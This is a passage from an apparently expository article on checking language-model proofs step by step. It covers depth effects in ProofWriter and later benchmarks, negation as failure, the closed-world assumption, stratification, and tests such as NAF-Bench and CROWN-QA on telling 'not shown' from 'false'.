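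The overall figure of 87.2% obscures most of the decline with depth because half of the test questions have no step to check. Of these, 8,000 have no proof, and the 2,000 at depth 0 only require finding a statement in the theory. The average over depths 1 to 5 is about 74% if each depth has equal weight. On a test of only depth-5 questions, the same model would score 13.8%.

The iterative version did much better on questions deeper than those in its training sets, because it only has to take one step at a time. After training on theories from the sets that go up to depth 3, it got 87.8% of its closed-world proofs right at depth 5, against 27.4% for the all-at-once version. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the questions in those sets stop at depth 3, while the iterative version trained on all the theories' conclusions, which in a few theories go as deep as 7. The iterative version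 did worse on easy questions, with 95.4% of proofs correct at depth 1 against 99.7%.

Iterative proofs are verified by construction, but the iterative version produced a wrong proof or none for about one in eight closed-world questions at depth 5. The table above counts only correct proofs as verified, so the iterative version's figure there would equal its share of correct proofs, 87.8%.

### How far current models can follow a chain

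These results describe a model from 2020 that learned deduction from artificial examples. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, don't have the same trouble at depth 4 or 5. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares them with models that answer directly, on questions about whether a chain of stated equivalences connects two items. The direct answers were wrong about 4% of the time at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. The reasoning models' error rate stayed below 1%, though it also rose as the chains got longer.

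Small models can follow very long simple chains before they fail. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests 16 models with freely downloadable weights on chains of the form "A; if A then B; if B then C". At 128 steps, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3, two mid-sized models not trained as reasoning models, made no mistakes. A model with 8 billion parameters got 70% right, but the confidence interval was wide (48% to 86%) because the number of trials was small.

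*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a different simple task, looking up a series of values and adding them, and reports the longest series each model could finish in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make one error in roughly 10,000 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Small differences in error rate per step, unnoticeable in a short proof, therefore lead to large differences in how many steps a model can complete.

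The decline returns with harder material. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, generated small Prolog programs, which consist of facts and rules. They asked eight reasoning models whether each program proves a given statement. Each program came with one statement that it proved and one that it didn't, because the researchers had altered a fact needed to prove the second. Guessing would therefore get 50%.

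All the models were almost perfect on shallow programs, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with the best until depth 12 and fell sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 did best but still dropped to 67% at depth 20. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Most of the models tested were also limited to 64,000 output tokens, and a higher limit might have helped.

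A proof of depth 20 in this test has many more than 20 steps, because most rules have two or more conditions that each need their own proof, and the full proof uses every rule in the program. At depth 22, the median program is 62,000 tokens long. That is probably why these models struggled here while weaker ones completed 128 steps of a plain chain.

To separate depth from length, the researchers wrote programs of about 2,600 tokens and asked questions of different depths about the same program. Four of the models took this second test:

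| Depth | Accuracy, program grows with depth | Length in tokens | Accuracy, program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

Depth and program length both affect accuracy. Between depth 0 and depth 10, accuracy fell by 29 points when the programs grew with depth, and by 17 points when their length was held fixed. The first row, for depth 0, is more surprising because these questions only ask whether the program contains a certain fact. The same models answered 99% of them correctly in a short program but 85.5% in a longer one.

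Querying each step separately avoids both problems, because each question stays short and takes one inference, however deep the proof is. ProofWriter's difficulty with depth was in writing the proofs, and the Prolog results give no reason to expect current models to have trouble with short, single-step questions.

On the Prolog problems, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models increasingly answered "unprovable" as depth grew, whether or not that was true, and GPT-5.5 did so to a lesser extent. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, each time wrongly marking a supported condition as unsupported. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at that depth but identified the missing fact in only 34 of them. A checker with this bias would appear to be good at catching errors in long proofs because it would reject nearly everything.

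### Errors in the proofs that models write

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) repeat something close to ProofWriter's self-check with much stronger models. The models wrote proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic, in a simple notation that a program can check. Among the nine leading models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of logical errors, at 0.9% of the lines it wrote, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 4.0%. If errors were independent, a 50-line proof would have no logical errors about 63% of the time at the lower rate and 13% at the higher one.

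Many of the errors were elementary. GPT-5.2 once concluded A15 from "A16 or A15". The researchers took one wrong step from each proof that had any, 928 steps across the nine models, and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all of them, gave counterexamples, and on average rated the mistakes between trivial and easy. So current models, like ProofWriter, write steps that they reject when asked about them separately. This is the best evidence that asking separately is worthwhile, even with the same model. But the test covered only steps known to be wrong, so it doesn't show how many correct steps the models would have rejected.

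The assumption that errors are independent is also poor. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 made 1,659 logical errors, or 5.5 per problem. If these had been scattered at random, about one proof in 300 would have had no errors, but they were concentrated in 91 proofs, averaging 18 in each. A rate per line can therefore greatly understate a model's reliability on most proofs and greatly overstate it on the worst ones.

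Some problems are harder than others, which is enough to produce clusters. Another possible cause is that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls this self-conditioning and reports that removing the earlier history from the context reduced it in models that answer without reasoning first. Prompting the models to verify their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. The improvement from removing the history supports asking about each step in a fresh context.

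Mathematical proofs in prose show a similar pattern, partly because of how wrong steps are counted. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Barkallah and colleagues later used, found that solutions tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions. Because the benchmark also counts steps that rely on an earlier mistake as wrong, one early error could make most of a solution's steps count as wrong, so the share of correct steps is a poor guide to the number of separate errors.

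### Checking longer proofs

Reading a proof and finding its first error is less sensitive to length than writing one, at least up to a point. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave models three sets of formal proofs to check, each time as a whole:

| Proofs | Length | Errors | Best model | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 short proofs | 31 lines on average | Mixed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94% | Slight decline for the top models |
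| 300 longer proofs with little nesting | 87 steps on average | 53 proofs with an error | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96% | Little, with the very longest family left out |
| 50 long, deeply nested proofs | 720 to 987 lines | 9 proofs with an error | Claude Opus 4.5, 65% | All four models tested did badly |

The percentages are for deciding whether the proof is correct and, if it isn't, finding the first error. On the third set, plain yes-or-no verdicts were hardly better, at 69% for Claude Opus 4.5, 66% for GPT-5.2, 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48% for GPT-5.4. Always answering "correct" would have scored 82%. Most of the weaker two models' wrong verdicts must have been rejections of correct proofs. GPT-5.4 got about 26 of the 50 verdicts wrong, but only nine proofs contained an error, so at least 17 of those verdicts must have rejected correct proofs.

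The long proofs differed in more than length, since they also had an average of 215 subproofs that each start from a temporary assumption. Still, a constant error rate per line would be enough to produce a decline of this size. If a model wrongly rejects one correct line in a thousand, it accepts 94% of correct 60-line proofs but only 43% of correct proofs with 839 lines, the average length in the third set. A nearly flat curve for short proofs is therefore weak evidence about long ones.

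More recent models still make mistakes when checking ordinary mathematical proofs of moderate length. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 200 proofs, half of which contained an error. The proofs came from a collection that averages about 14 steps per proof. The models saw the whole proof and labelled each step. Claude Opus 5 labelled every step correctly in 80.3% of the proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 78.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 75.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71.7%.

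Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, which came from an automatic procedure. In an audit of the larger collection, another model checked 30 steps labeled wrong from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, and judged 13 in each class to be sound. All four models also disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. The true scores could be somewhat higher, but they are still far below ProofWriter's near-perfect scores on single-rule questions, where the premises are complete and the language follows fixed patterns.

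Barkallah and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between reading a whole proof and checking it in parts. The average amount of text in each query grew with the proof's length for whole-proof reading but stayed about the same for Pseudo-Formalization's modules. That may be why the modules helped to find more errors in research papers but not in competition solutions, which are shorter. But research papers are also harder, and the comparison doesn't separate length from difficulty the way the Prolog test separated depth from length.

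## Steps that depend on something not being provable

Charlie's proof never uses rule 10, under which anyone young and not kind is big. "Not kind" is a negated condition: it requires some statement not to hold. Erin is young, so rule 10 makes her big if she counts as not kind. None of the eight statements is about whether she is kind. Whether rule 10 applies to her therefore depends on what "not" means in a rule.

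### What "not" means in a rule

Explicit negation requires a proof of the negative statement. In the five-step proof about the lion, one step derives that the tiger is not red from a rule that anything that chases the dog is not red, and the next step uses this conclusion as a premise. A checker can treat "The tiger is not red" like any other intermediate conclusion.

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a system for answering queries that may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Rule 11 is the only rule that makes anyone kind, and it requires Erin to be blue. No fact states that she is blue, and no rule makes anyone blue. Every attempt to prove that Erin is kind therefore fails, so under negation as failure she counts as not kind.

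Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, introduced the closed-world assumption with the example of an airline's flight data. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, we conclude that it doesn't. The assumption avoids the need to record negative facts. In another of Reiter's examples, with four teachers and three students, four entries record who teaches whom, and recording who doesn't would take eight more. But Reiter warns that leaving the negative facts out "presumes total knowledge about the domain". *When Absence Is Evidence*, a 2026 test of language models, likewise accepts missing evidence as a "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question.

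Reiter's assumption and Clark's rule can give different results. Suppose that a theory has only two rules, that anyone friendly is helpful and that anyone helpful is friendly. Nothing proves that Erin is friendly, so Reiter's assumption makes that statement false. But a search that follows the rules backwards alternates between them and never ends. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) explains that Clark's rule applies only when the search fails after finitely many steps, because no general method can decide whether a statement is provable. ProofWriter's theories are small enough that a program can always decide this.

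*PrologMCP* (2026), a tool that connects language models to the programming language Prolog, includes a prompt that uses another convention. In it, "not kind" in a rule means only that no given fact states that the person is kind. Under this convention, Charlie counts as not kind, even though rule 11 proves the opposite. The question to the checker should therefore state which convention applies. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models follow the convention they are given.

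### Why the cited premises are no longer enough

Under the closed-world assumption, the eight statements prove that Erin is quiet:

1. Erin is young (fact 1) and not kind (nothing proves that she is), so by rule 10 Erin is big.
2. Erin is big and young, so by rule 18 Erin is quiet.

If we add a ninth statement, "Erin is blue", rule 11 makes Erin kind, so rule 10 no longer applies to her. No other rule makes anyone big, so neither conclusion follows any longer.

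| | Eight statements, closed world | Eight statements, open world | "Erin is blue" added, closed world | "Erin is blue" added, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin is kind | False | Unknown | True | True |
| Erin is big | True | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Erin is quiet | True | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Does "Erin is big" follow from "Erin is young", "Erin is not kind" and rule 10? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

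The last row is the question that the checker would receive in a step-by-step check. The answer is the same in every column because the new statement could not change anything in the question.

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from the premises a step cites also follows from the whole theory containing them. This property is called monotonicity, and it lets a checker ignore the rest of the theory. Apt and Bol point out that every approach to negation in their survey lacks it. Their smallest example has one rule, "p if q", and no facts. Nothing proves p, so "not p" follows. Adding q as a fact makes p provable, so "not p" no longer follows.

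Leaving "Erin is not kind" out of the question doesn't help. The checker then receives only "Erin is young" and rule 10. Under the closed-world assumption the correct answer is still yes, because nothing in those two statements proves that Erin is kind.

A short context makes an ordinary condition harder to satisfy, which exposes the bad shortcut from "Charlie is big" to "Charlie is quiet", but it makes a negated condition easier to satisfy. For example, the step "Charlie is young and not kind, so by rule 10 Charlie is big" is wrong because the theory proves that Charlie is kind. But a checker that sees only "Charlie is young" and rule 10 should answer yes under the closed-world assumption. Even a perfect checker would miss this error, because the question omits the facts and rules that prove Charlie is kind.

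A check against the whole theory can also go out of date. Apt and Bol use the standard example of Tweety, a bird that flies unless it is abnormal in this respect, as penguins are. The theory proves that Tweety flies until somebody adds that Tweety is a penguin. An ordinary proof stays valid whatever is added to the theory, but a proof with a negated condition needs a new check after each addition.

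### Partial and full verification

ProofWriter's proofs show where they rely on negation as failure. Besides labels for given facts and for conclusions, the notation has labels such as "naf1" for statements that the proof takes to be false because nothing proves them. In this notation, Erin's proof would look roughly like this:

`# rule18%conc1 & # rule10%conc2 & fact1 naf1 fact1`

The "#" introduces a rule with its conclusion, and the rule's conditions follow, with "&" before a pair of them. Rule 18 gives conc1 ("Erin is quiet") from conc2 ("Erin is big") and fact 1. Rule 10 gives conc2 from fact 1 and naf1 ("Erin is not kind"). In the proof graph, naf1 is a leaf, a point that no arrow leads to. The given facts are leaves too, but a program can look those up in the theory, which doesn't contain naf1.

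Tafjord and colleagues call their verification partial for closed-world proofs with leaves that depend on something not being provable, because it relies on unchecked negative statements that only the full theory could confirm. They call verification full for open-world proofs, where every negative statement must be derived or appear among the facts.

The share of proofs that pass differs by less than three percentage points between the two worlds at every depth, but a pass can show less in the closed world. If the checker is right about every step, a verified open-world proof shows that its conclusion follows from the theory. The closed-world proof about Erin shows only that she is quiet if nothing in the theory proves that she is kind. Charlie's proof has no negated leaf, so a pass means the same thing in both worlds.

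The similar rates are also weak evidence that the negated leaves were sound, because they include only proofs that matched one on a complete list of correct proofs. A proof that wrongly assumed that Charlie was not kind should have failed that comparison whatever the checker answered, but without such a list nothing would have caught the error.

The iterative version of ProofWriter has the whole theory in its context when it takes a step, so it could in principle get negated conditions right. But with a negated condition, a step that looks like a single rule application involves ruling out proofs of any depth. This may be one reason its proofs were correct less often in the closed world than in the open one at depths 1 to 4 (88.9% against 96.5% at depth 4). At depth 5, however, they were correct slightly more often in the closed world.

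A negated leaf is easier to refute than to confirm. If the theory contains "Erin is blue", a short proof of "Erin is kind" from that fact and rule 11 refutes the leaf "Erin is not kind", and a checker can verify that proof from its cited premises. Confirming the leaf requires showing that no proof of "Erin is kind" exists. If a checker searches for one and finds nothing, the leaf is still unverified unless the search was exhaustive.

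Some answers have no steps to check. If it can't be proved that Dave is kind, ProofWriter should answer "false" in the closed world when asked whether he is kind, and write "None" in place of a proof. If asked whether Dave is *not* kind, it should answer "true", again with "None". A model that overlooked an existing proof would also write "None", and no question about a step could reveal the mistake. In the open world, an answer of "unknown" also comes without a proof, so full verification covers an open-world system's proofs but not its "unknown" answers.

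### Negation that goes in a circle

Some sets of rules leave no right answer for a check to confirm, because neither yes nor no is consistent with them. Suppose the theory had an extra rule that anyone quiet is kind. If Erin is not kind, rule 10 makes her big, so she is quiet and therefore kind. If she is kind, rule 10 doesn't apply, so nothing makes her big or quiet, and nothing proves her kind.

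Other circular rules allow too many answers. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) gives an example in which an old donkey will be sold if nothing proves that it is a musician, and any donkey counts as a musician if nothing proves that it will be sold. One consistent outcome is that the donkey will be sold, and another is that it is a musician. The proof of each outcome has a single step that relies on the other being unprovable. If a checker is given only the cited premises, both proofs pass, although the two outcomes exclude each other.

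Stratification rules out such circles. Apt and Bol define it with a graph of which properties depend on which. Each rule adds an arrow from the property in its conclusion to each property in its conditions, and the arrow is negative if the condition is negated. A theory is stratified if no cycle in this graph contains a negative arrow. One can then sort the properties into layers so that each rule negates only properties from layers below that of its conclusion. For the eight statements, blue, white, kind and young can form the lower layer, and big and quiet the upper one. One can then work out who is kind before applying rule 10.

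A stratified theory has one standard model, an assignment of true and false that doesn't depend on how one draws the layers. Without layers, the closed-world assumption can contradict the theory. In Reiter's example, the data contain only "a or b". Neither a nor b is provable, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the data. Rule 10 causes the same problem if one reads it as an ordinary "if … then" statement. Since Erin is young, the rule implies that she is kind or big, but ordinary logic proves neither. Reiter showed that the contradiction cannot arise in consistent data whose statements each have at most one positive part. Rules without negated conditions meet this requirement. Rule 10 doesn't, but layers prevent the contradiction because "kind" is evaluated first and comes out false, and rule 10 then proves that Erin is big.

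The original RuleTaker data were supposed to follow these restrictions but occasionally didn't. Tafjord and colleagues found three faults:

- Some theories contained negative facts such as "Bob is not red", or rules with negative conclusions. These are redundant in a closed world, and Datalog, the simple rule language behind the data, doesn't allow them.
- Some rules had a negated condition about an unspecified person, such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy". To apply such a rule, one has to know who the theory's "someone" could be, which no single statement settles.
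- A bug in the program that tested for stratification let through a few theories with circular negation, which could have several valid sets of answers.

The last fault is the most serious for a benchmark, since a model could be marked wrong for a consistent answer. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the theories with the same mix of facts, rules and conditions. They also made the open-world theories stratified, but kept their negative facts and negative conclusions, which an open world requires.

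### Certifying that no proof exists

*Open Horn Type Theory* (2025) uses the term "underivability certificate" for a formal proof that a statement cannot be derived, as opposed to a report that nobody has found a derivation. Erin's proof needs such a certificate for "Erin is kind", or at least some reason to believe one could be given.

The simplest remedy is to ask a separate question about each negated leaf, with the whole theory as context. The checker receives all eight statements and is asked whether Erin is kind, and the leaf passes if the answer is "false". On small theories, ProofWriter misjudged only about 1% of the questions that had no proof. But this method gives up the short context, and the checker again has to follow chains of any depth. Newer models may also accept negated leaves that they should reject. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found a bias towards "unprovable" on deep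 Prolog programs, and a checker with that bias would accept nearly every negated leaf. Even when "false" is correct, it comes with no argument that anyone else could inspect.

#### Tracing every rule

The checker can instead ask for the argument. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section on the complete knowledge assumption, defines failure recursively. A statement fails if every rule that could conclude it fails, and a rule fails if at least one of its conditions does. A statement that is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule fails at once. For Erin this gives two steps:

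1. No fact states that Erin is blue and no rule makes anyone blue, so "Erin is blue" fails.
2. No fact states that Erin is kind. Only rule 11 could make her kind, and it requires her to be blue, so "Erin is kind" fails.

Showing that something can't be proved usually takes more work than proving it. If any of five rules could make someone kind, a proof needs only one of them, but showing that no proof exists means ruling out all five. Each step also depends on a claim about the whole theory, such as "only rule 11 could make her kind". A program can easily check such a claim if the rules are in a formal language, but if they are in prose, somebody has to read all of them.

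Clark's "completed data base" makes these claims explicit. Completion turns each "if" into "if and only if", so a person is kind if and only if they are blue, and blue if and only if they are Charlie. Given that Erin and Charlie are different people, "Erin is not kind" follows by ordinary logic. A checker can once again verify each step from its cited premises, provided that the definitions are complete. If somebody adds "Erin is blue", the definition of "blue" changes, and the old proof cites a premise that is no longer there.

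Tracing fails when rules form a loop, as with the friendly and helpful people. The search never ends, so it never establishes failure.

#### Listing what can be derived

A list of statements can serve as a witness instead. Take everything that the theory says or implies about who is blue, white, kind or young:

- Charlie is blue.
- Dave is white.
- Erin is young.
- Charlie is kind.
- Charlie is young.

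The list includes all the given facts about these four properties. Only rules 11 and 12 conclude anything about these properties, and when applied to statements on the list, they produce only statements already on it. "Erin is kind" isn't on the list, so it cannot be derived.

Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues proved the general result behind this argument in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*. A set of statements is a model of a theory if it contains the given facts and everything the rules derive from its statements. Every derivable statement is in every model, so a statement missing from even one model cannot be derived. Their result is for rules without negation, so a theory with negated conditions needs a separate list for each layer. Unlike tracing, a list works even when the rules form a loop. For example, if a theory has only the two rules about friendly and helpful people, the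 empty list is a model, which shows that nobody is provably friendly.

The list can still work if it includes facts that aren't derivable. If it also included "Dave is kind" and "Dave is young", the rules would still derive nothing outside the list, and "Erin is kind" would still not be on it. A list that omits a derivable fact doesn't work, but the check detects the omission because either a given fact is missing or a rule derives a fact that isn't on the list.

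The iterative ProofWriter generates such a list whenever it answers a question. On theories in the deepest closed-world set, it found exactly the right conclusions 93.9% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a model that wrote all the conclusions at once. Both models were trained on shallower theories.

The main drawback is the number of facts to check. Tantow and colleagues tested their checker on a medical knowledge base from which a rule engine derived more than 1.8 million facts. The checker confirmed proofs of 1,000 randomly chosen conclusions in less than half a second, but to show that something is *not* derivable, it would have to go through every fact that might be relevant, which could be most of the 1.8 million. Tantow and colleagues note that their test for models still lacks the optimizations that large cases need.

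#### Using a solver

A logic solver can take over the whole task, so that no language model has to judge whether something is provable. Eiter and colleagues survey explanation tools for answer set programming, a form of logic programming built around negation as failure. Its solvers compute the consistent outcomes of a set of rules. Someone must first translate the theory into formal rules, though, and if a rule is mistranslated, the solver can correctly solve the wrong problem. The solver may also have bugs. Tantow and colleagues built their independent checker because even mature, well-tested rule engines are rarely free of them.

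A solver's explanation can still contain the kind of leaf that caused the problem, a statement that is assumed false. For example, the tool xASP2 explains why the donkey will be sold by drawing a tree in which "the donkey is a musician" is marked as assumed false. xASP2 does separate statements that are false in every outcome from those it has to assume false, and it keeps the set of assumptions as small as possible. Another tool, xclingo, explains only statements that hold, so it cannot explain why one does not.

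#### Switching to an open world

The last option is to drop negation as failure and require a proof of every negative statement. Every step can then be checked in the ordinary way, but many conclusions can no longer be proved unless somebody supplies the negative facts, which usually far outnumber the positive ones. With only the eight statements, we can't prove that Erin is big or that she is quiet. If the theory's writer knows that Erin is not kind, adding this as a fact restores both conclusions. If somebody later adds "Erin is blue", the theory will contradict itself, which is easier to notice than the unannounced loss of a conclusion.

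Some rules need explicit negation. In an example by the computer scientist John McCarthy, a school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is approaching. Negation as failure would let the driver cross without looking, because nothing proves that a train is coming.

Mathematical proofs normally use explicit negation too. To show that an equation has no solution, a mathematician assumes that it has one and derives a contradiction. An unsuccessful search for solutions does not prove this unless it covered every case. Negated leaves are therefore mostly a problem in databases, rules with exceptions and other material where people leave negative facts unstated.

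## Whether models can tell "not shown" from "false"

Only steps with a negated condition require a checker to interpret missing information correctly. Suppose a step relies on "Erin is not kind", and nothing in the question shows whether she is. If the question gives only part of what is known, the condition is unknown, and a checker that treats every unsupported statement as false will wrongly accept the step. If the statements are complete (the closed-world assumption), the condition holds, and a checker that requires an explicit negative statement will raise a false alarm.

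Two experiments from 2026 show how to test whether a checker can tell "not shown" from "false" before relying on it. NAF-Bench tests whether models apply the meaning of "not" that the prompt specifies. CROWN-QA tests whether they detect that a record is too incomplete to support a "no".

### Four readings of "not"

*Not What You Meant*, which introduces NAF-Bench, illustrates the problem with a program of four rules and no facts:

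- a holds if b holds.
- b holds if c does not.
- c holds if d does not.
- d holds if b does not.

Does a hold? That depends on b, which is caught in a loop. If b is true, then d is false, so c is true, so b is false. If b is false, then d is true, so c is false, so b is true. Logicians have several ways of dealing with such a loop, and the four in NAF-Bench all give different results:

| Reading | Question it answers | Does a hold? |
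|---|---|---|
| Negation as failure, as Prolog carries it out (SLDNF) | Does the search for a proof of a succeed or fail? | Neither, because the search never ends |
| Well-founded | Do the facts and rules settle a either way? | Undefined |
| Credulous | Is a true in at least one consistent outcome? | No |
| Skeptical | Is a true in every consistent outcome? | Yes |

The last two readings use "stable models", which are the consistent outcomes from the donkey example. A set of statements is stable if using it to decide which negated conditions hold, then deriving everything that follows, reproduces the set exactly. The program above has no stable model. The credulous answer is therefore no, because no stable model makes a true. The skeptical answer is yes, but only vacuously, because there is no stable model in which a is false.

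The well-founded reading uses two estimates of which statements are true. If we assume that nothing is true, every negated condition holds and the rules derive all four statements. If we assume that all four are true, no negated condition holds and the rules derive nothing. Repeating the procedure only alternates between these two results. A statement in both estimates is true, one in neither is false, and any other is undefined. All four statements here are in only one estimate, so they are all undefined.

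The donkey example has two stable models. The donkey will be sold in one and is a musician in the other. "The donkey will be sold" is therefore true on the credulous reading, false on the skeptical reading and undefined on the well-founded reading, and a Prolog search for it never ends. The four readings agree when there is no loop, so Erin's proof has the same result under each.

### What NAF-Bench found

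The main test has 120 generated programs, 30 with no loop and 30 with each of three kinds of loop. All have the same nominal size, with a chain of eight rules leading to the query. Logic solvers certified the right answer under each reading, so the labels don't depend on human judgment. The researchers put the rules into English and asked about each program five times, once under each of the four readings and once without naming a reading, for 600 prompts in total. The possible answers were "definitely yes", "definitely no" and "cannot be determined".

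The table gives the percentage of correct answers under each named reading. The last column comes from a separate test that presented the same rules in four different orders, and shows how often a model's answer changed even though the logic stayed the same.

| Model | SLDNF | Well-founded | Credulous | Skeptical | Changed with rule order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
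| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 81 | 100 | 98 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59 | 74 | 72 | 61 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43 | 31 | 72 | 64 | 67 |
| Llama3-8B | 31 | 36 | 62 | 67 | 64 |

o4-mini, an older reasoning model from OpenAI, did worst under the well-founded reading, where three quarters of the right answers are "undefined". In one of its written solutions, it correctly marks the statements in the loop as undefined. It then reaches a statement that depends on them, notes that this has no founded support, and concludes that it is false. From there the "false" passes down the whole chain to the query. This is the error that matters for a checker, and it occurs in a model that can recite the right rule.

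The three open-weight models were much weaker. On questions whose right answer was "undefined", Llama3-8B answered yes or no 74% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's low score is partly a formatting problem, because about 80% of its solutions to these questions reached "undefined" somewhere but only 26% ended with the matching option.

Some of the right answers were also accidental. When a program has no stable model, the skeptical answer is yes, but a model that ignores the word "not" and follows the rules forward will answer yes too. Llama3-8B got 25 of 30 such questions right, and Qwen got 23. They got 2 and 3 right on the same programs under the credulous reading, where the answer is no. A test that rewards careless reading in this way will overstate a bad checker's ability.

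Program size had little effect on the open models, whose accuracy didn't decline steadily as programs grew deeper or wider. Loops mattered far more. Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 got about 80% right on programs without a loop, but between 30% and 52% on programs of the same size with a loop. Accuracy did fall sharply with depth on the Prolog problems, but those programs grew to tens of thousands of tokens. NAF-Bench's programs are short enough that a model's understanding of "not" is the main obstacle.

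When the question didn't name a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers on all 120 programs. They gave a definite answer if every consistent outcome agreed, and otherwise chose "cannot be determined". This policy is sensible but matches none of the four readings, so even the best models will apply a convention of their own if the question doesn't specify one.

### Three remedies

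The researchers tried three remedies on weaker models, using 44 questions under the well-founded reading. One was to have the model translate the rules into a formal program and leave the reasoning to a solver. Another was a prompt that made the model state the value of every statement before answering. These are the percentages of right answers, with unreadable answers counted as wrong:

| Model | Direct answer | Values stated first | Translated for a solver |
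|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59 | 82 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 45 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama3-8B | 48 | 48 | 70 |

Translation helped most, but it also caused many of the remaining failures. DeepSeek-R1 produced a usable program for only 38 of the 44 questions. Stronger models can probably do better, since *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models are good at correcting such programs using the solver's messages.

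The third remedy was fine-tuning, or further training, on worked solutions that solvers had certified. It raised a small Gemma model's score from 41% to 91%. But when the same questions used more abstract wording that wasn't in the training, the model got 28 of 44 right, compared with 30 before fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to handle one style of question, so anyone who trains a checker this way should test it on wording it hasn't seen.

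A perfect score on NAF-Bench is limited evidence that models can tell "not shown" from "false", because the programs are synthetic and the main comparison tested the frontier models at only one size. Skill with "not" in formal rules also may not carry over to ordinary language. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer only 60% of the time and otherwise repeated the original answer, which the negation had made wrong.

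### When the evidence justifies a "no"

NAF-Bench always gives the model the whole program. In practice, a checker may see only an excerpt, a search result or a summary, and first has to work out whether anything is missing. CROWN-QA, from *When Absence Is Evidence*, tests this on questions where the evidence never contains the thing asked about, so the only choice is between "no" and "unknown".

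"No" is right only if the evidence is complete for its stated scope and that scope includes everything the question asks about. For example, a complete list of a conference's main-track papers can't show that no paper in any track has a certain title.

The core of the benchmark is 2,500 matched pairs, whose members share the same question and facts and differ only in how the evidence is described. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both members list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The answer is no in the first member, where the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and unknown in the second, where they come from the "highlights digest". The second member's evidence is incomplete in this way in half of the pairs, and complete but for the wrong scope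 in the other half.

A model can go wrong in two directions. Over-closure means answering "no" when the evidence leaves the matter open, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies a "no". Each cell below gives the over-closure rate and then the under-closure rate, in percent:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
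| Rule stated | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if uncertain | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rule, then a second look at the answer | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |

All three models leaned towards "no" when the prompt didn't state the rule. Qwen got both members right in 43% of pairs, Haiku in 48% and Gemma in 23%. Random guessing would get 25%. Stating the rule and asking for reasoning raised these figures to 68%, 80% and 71%.

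The models did worst on evidence whose partial coverage was only implied, like the highlights digest. With the rule and reasoning, they solved about 95% or more of the complete-versus-partial pairs when the coverage was stated, either plainly ("this is the complete list") or in paraphrase. When only the type of source indicated the coverage, Haiku solved 15% of the pairs, Qwen 9% and Gemma 6%. The models were nearly always right about the complete member of each pair, but they also treated partial sources, such as an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary", as full records.

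A "no" requires the briefing summary to be complete, and nothing establishes that it is. One could still dispute these labels, which follow from the benchmark's design and not from human annotators, because a summary could list everything. The weakness also appeared in a smaller test with real conference proceedings. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku was right every time it saw the full title lists of both collections in question, 98% of the time when it saw the full list of only one, and 28% of the time when it saw a selection of titles from both.

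### Prompts that move the errors

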